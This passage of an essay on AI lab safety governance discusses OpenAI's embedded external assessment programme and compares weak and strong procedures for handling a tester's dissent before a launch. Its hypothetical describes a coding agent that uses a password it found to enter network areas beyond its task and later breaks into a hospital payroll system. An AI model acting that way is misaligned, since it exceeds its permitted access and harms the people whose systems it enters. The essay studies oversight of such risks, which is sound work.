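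OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The terms for outside evaluators vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week project by staff whom OpenAI must approve. Transluce has editorial control of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of OpenAI's board receives the unredacted findings, and Transluce can complain directly to the committee about disagreements with OpenAI over access or redactions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar OpenAI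 from requesting redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

Critics think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to more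 people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

That rule largely prevents Apollo from serving as a confidential channel for dissent. If an OpenAI employee wanted to tell an outsider that a manager had ignored a test result, the company would know before the employee got far. An Anthropic employee could more easily mention it to the METR team, but METR is there to assess the company and cannot reverse a decision.

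The programmes could still help people like Owen indirectly. If an independent team checks the same evidence and agrees with him, he has less reason to doubt himself, and his company will find it harder to ignore the problem. If the team disagrees with him after careful review, he may accept the decision more easily than if only the product team had rejected his view. Both effects depend on his learning what the assessors found. If staff can read the full report, heavy redaction of the public version would affect him less than it affects the public.

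### One launch under two procedures

Suppose Owen is testing an AI coding agent that his company plans to release on Thursday. On Monday he finds that in 6 of 400 runs the agent used a password it had come across to enter a part of the test network it did not need for its task. He wants to delay the release by two weeks, but the product lead thinks a filter will solve the problem.

Under a weak procedure, Owen's manager, who reports to the product lead, asks him to call the problem "minor" in his summary, and he does. At Wednesday's meeting the product lead thanks him for raising it, and the launch goes ahead. Four months later the agent gets into a hospital's payroll system. Owen can't find out who made the decision or whether that person had read his results. He has good reason to be angry with the company, and reason to be ashamed that he called the problem "minor".

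Under a strong procedure, Owen's manager reports to a head of safety who has no launch targets. On Tuesday Owen and the product lead write a joint page that lists the intrusions in 6 of 400 runs as an agreed fact and the filter as the point in dispute. A named executive outside the product line has one day to decide. She has the filter tested and learns that it would have stopped only four of the six intrusions. She approves a Friday release limited to customers who run the agent on isolated machines. She explains in writing why she thinks isolation makes a two-week delay unnecessary, and says that any confirmed intrusion will end the release. She also gives Owen the authority to end it himself.

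Four months later, a hospital ignores the restriction and the agent gets into its payroll system. Owen did not get the delay he wanted and will probably still be upset. But he knows who decided and why, and his own report said what he believed, so he has less reason to feel betrayed or ashamed. If he overlooked a warning in the monitoring logs, however, his power to end the release could make him feel worse than he would have under the weak procedure.

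The strong procedure delayed the launch by one day, but real disputes can take much longer. The NRC's panels work for months, which is far too slow for most AI launches. A short deadline for the first decision, followed by a slower appeal, would keep most of the benefit, as long as the company can still restrict or withdraw the product. A company can't easily withdraw a model once anyone can download its files, so that kind of release justifies a longer wait. Delay also harms users when the objection turns out to be wrong. OpenAI already makes some sacrifices for safety. Constantin reports that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed, and that the company paused about two weeks of training in August.

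Adding reviewers can also make each one feel less responsible. If five people have to approve a launch, each may assume that another has read Owen's results carefully, and afterwards none will feel that the decision was theirs. That might spare them guilt, but it makes the decision worse and leaves Owen with nobody to question. Naming one person to decide, and treating everyone else's views as advice, avoids most of these problems.

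The greatest danger to staff may be a procedure that carefully records dissent but never changes a decision. An employee might write three excellent objections, receive three polite replies and give up, and the company could then cite the employee's silence as evidence that all was well. Publishing how many dissents changed a decision would help staff notice this, but the figure could mislead. A low figure might mean only that most objections were wrong, and a company could raise it by giving way on trivial ones.

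A better check would be to ask dissenters, some months later, whether the written reasons had answered the argument they made. The NRC addresses part of this problem by having the panel and the employee agree on a summary of her concerns at the start. This makes it harder for a manager to reject a weaker version of her view, though he can still reject the view itself.
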